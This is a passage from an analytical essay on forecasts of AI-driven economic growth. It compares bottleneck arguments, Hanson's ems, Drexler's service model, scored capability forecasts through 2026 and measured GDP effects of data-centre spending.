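Amodei also considered bottlenecks but forecast much faster progress. In an October 2024 essay, he proposed estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much additional intelligence helps with a task when other things are also in short supply. For example, cells grow at their own pace, and a clinical trial needs patients and a regulator's permission. He still thought AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, a tenfold speedup is possible only if at most 10% of the work cannot be sped up. Amodei argued that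 such limits loosen with time, as when researchers find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they previously had to learn from live animals.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also use medicine as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (AI as Normal Technology, November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. AI may well speed up drug discovery while trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues object to people who stop at that observation, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to change. They therefore treat institutions as a bottleneck that people can ease, though not quickly. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion), Narayanan expects AI's effects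 to take decades.

Like Vinding's forecast, this one could hold even if machines are becoming more intelligent. But in a July 2026 keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. Even then, he doubted that anything a company achieved in its lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

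### When AI labour costs less than a wage

The forecast of explosive growth starts from an investment decision. Suppose a machine can do one office worker's whole job, costs $50,000 to build and uses $10,000 of electricity a year. If companies pay $60,000 a year for that work, the machine earns its owner $50,000 a year, enough to build another. Owners who spend all their earnings on more machines would double the number every year, while a human workforce takes decades to double.

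As machines multiply, the pay for their work falls. When it reaches $20,000 a year, each machine earns $10,000 after electricity. That buys a fifth of a new machine, so the number of machines grows by 20% a year and doubles in just under four years. When pay falls to $10,000, it covers only the electricity, and growth stops. Growth can pick up again if machines get cheaper to build. If the work paid $20,000 a year and a machine cost $10,000 to build, the number would again double every year.

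The outcome therefore depends on whether machines can help make chips, factories and power stations. If they can, more labour lowers the cost of the next machine; otherwise, demand for chips and electricity raises that cost and growth slows. One reader suggested to Vinding a version of Model 2 that ends in an explosion. In this version, thinking is only one bottleneck among many and machines overtake people gradually, but the economy could still take off if the new labour built many more chip factories and mines. On that view, the efficiency limits Vinding describes matter less, because growth comes from building more machines, even if each one is no better than the last. Vinding doubts that software could cause such a boom in hardware and energy.

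For a fair number of software tasks, a model may already cost a few percent of what a person does. But the argument depends on machines that can replace a worker entirely. If an agent can do only some of a worker's tasks, the employer still pays someone a full wage to do the rest.

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out this kind of future in the most detail. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of scanned human brains. An em is no more intelligent than the person it came from. It can do any desk job that person could do, and an employer can make a thousand copies of it. Competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on, and the economy doubles every month or so.

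Hanson also looks for precedents in economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became roughly 280 times as fast with the change to farming and 60 times as fast with the change to industry. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier changes are very little to extrapolate from, and Vinding cites the slowdown since 1960 as evidence that a third may not come.

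In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a future in which AI consists of many services that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. In this model, some services develop new ones, and progress speeds up as they take over more AI research. The improvement happens across the whole collection, without requiring any single system to rewrite itself or have long-term goals of its own.

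Hanson and Drexler both think very fast growth is likely, though they reject the idea of one machine that improves itself until it dominates the world. In Hanson's model, growth comes from multiplying ems, which are whole minds with human motives that look for work and compete for pay, so the boom begins only when a machine can do an entire job. Drexler instead expects services to multiply, and these have no motives and can speed up research one task at a time. Programming skill also matters more in his model, because a system that is very good at developing software can develop the missing services.

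Hanson doubts that skill in one field carries over to others so easily. He wrote *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on the blog Overcoming Bias after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace. In it, he compares present AI to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. They would learn many other jobs well, but the country wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world doesn't need much of it. Hanson bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks for learning, so a machine that became superhuman at mathematics and programming would not learn other work much faster. If he is right, even runaway improvement in those two fields would take decades to spread through the economy.

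This is compatible with his forecast for ems, which can do every desk job from the start. It matches the contingent world that Epoch AI described, in which skills are separate.

The word "explosive" covers very different growth rates. In a 2021 report, Davidson used it for growth of more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in 2.6 years or less, and gave that a better than 10% chance before 2100. The word would also cover an economy that doubled every two months, which would grow by 6,300% a year. Davidson also gave a roughly 40% chance that by 2100 the economy would be doubling only about every 50 years, though he said that estimate was unstable.

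### How forecasts of capability turned out

In an appendix added in 2023 and updated until September 2024, Vinding argued that AI progress would probably slow down within a few years. He relied partly on a 2022 analysis by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, who calculated that if the computing used for the largest models kept growing at the average rate seen since about 2012, it would soon cost more than US GDP. They concluded that the trend was unlikely to last beyond 2026. Vinding added that memory was improving far more slowly than models were growing, and that developers were running out of high-quality text.

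The calculation about cost was sound. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. That covers far more than training and is still nowhere near the whole economy. Spending may yet rise much further. *The $10 trillion question* (Brookings, 2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in total spending between 2025 and 2032. This would average 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways or the telecommunications boom took at the time.

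Capabilities sped up instead of slowing down. Vinding had assumed that they would roughly follow computing power, but developers found other ways to improve them, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This error is awkward for the access account because Vinding's argument gave too little weight to a fall in the cost of reaching a given capability, which is what the account says is happening.

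Many others made the same mistake. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since most of what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

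| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's, but he had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. The largest forecasting error was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, was about 2054.

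Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated what steady progress looks like on a percentage scale. A model whose score doubles from 2% to 4% is improving about as fast as one that goes from 10% to 20%, although the first gain looks trivial.

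"Almost everyone" may be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also fairly close for two benchmarks of programming and computer use, but about 20 points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking. These forecasters therefore expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. However, they were predicting only about a year ahead or less, and the jump from 40% to 94% came after the period they forecast.

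Real work has also progressed more slowly than test scores. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*. Naam found that OpenAI's agents were behind that scenario on research tasks, and reads internal data from Google the same way. But Todd finds that the leading company's revenue is well ahead of the scenario, at around $65 billion a year in September compared with $38 billion, so customers evidently pay a lot for systems that can't yet do long jobs alone.

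A fast rise in scores fits both accounts, so this evidence does little to distinguish them. The missed forecasts in mathematics are more informative, because forecasters had expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems nobody had solved. Todd also expected that gap, giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a previously unsolved problem by the end of 2027.

### What has happened to economic growth

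Forecasts for the economy have done much better. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found a similar pattern in earlier forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

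Furman estimated the effect of the data-centre boom with the large model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for their forecasts. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which add to investment but not to what the country produces. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP, and the simulated effect is almost the same. The effect is about 0.6% if it includes the rise in share prices that came with the boom, which makes people feel richer and spend more. Furman cautions that this is one model's estimate, not a definitive one, and that the share of imports could be even higher.

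Near-full employment is a bottleneck here too, because the extra demand tends to push up interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

But the 0.3% figure measures what building data centres adds to the economy, and would be much the same if the buildings stood empty. Both growth forecasts depend mainly on how much more people produce with AI's help, which Furman left out of the simulation. He believes a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found that most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate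 generative AI.

Programming should show an effect first, since AI has improved most there. Hanson notes that economists would expect programmers' total wages to rise if AI made them much more productive, but those wages haven't risen noticeably. A reader replied that agents had been clearly useful for only about a year, and that companies hadn't yet been through a full round of annual reviews and hiring plans. That reply seems fair for now, but it will become less convincing each year. Total wages could also stay flat if companies were replacing programmers instead of hiring more of them.

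Growth has been slow, as Vinding, Jones, and Kapoor and colleagues expected, and their forecasts deserve some credit for that. Slow growth is weaker evidence against an explosion, because a model that ends in explosive growth can look very much like a gradual one until late in the process. In the basic example, even unlimited AI raises output only fivefold while 20% of the work is still to be automated, and at most a hundredfold when 1% is left. Hanson's ems and the machines in the investment example would not affect growth until somebody could build them. An earlier sign would be chips and power stations becoming cheaper to build because machines were doing more of the work. Carollo and colleagues found that in 2026 the boom was instead pushing up the price of memory chips.
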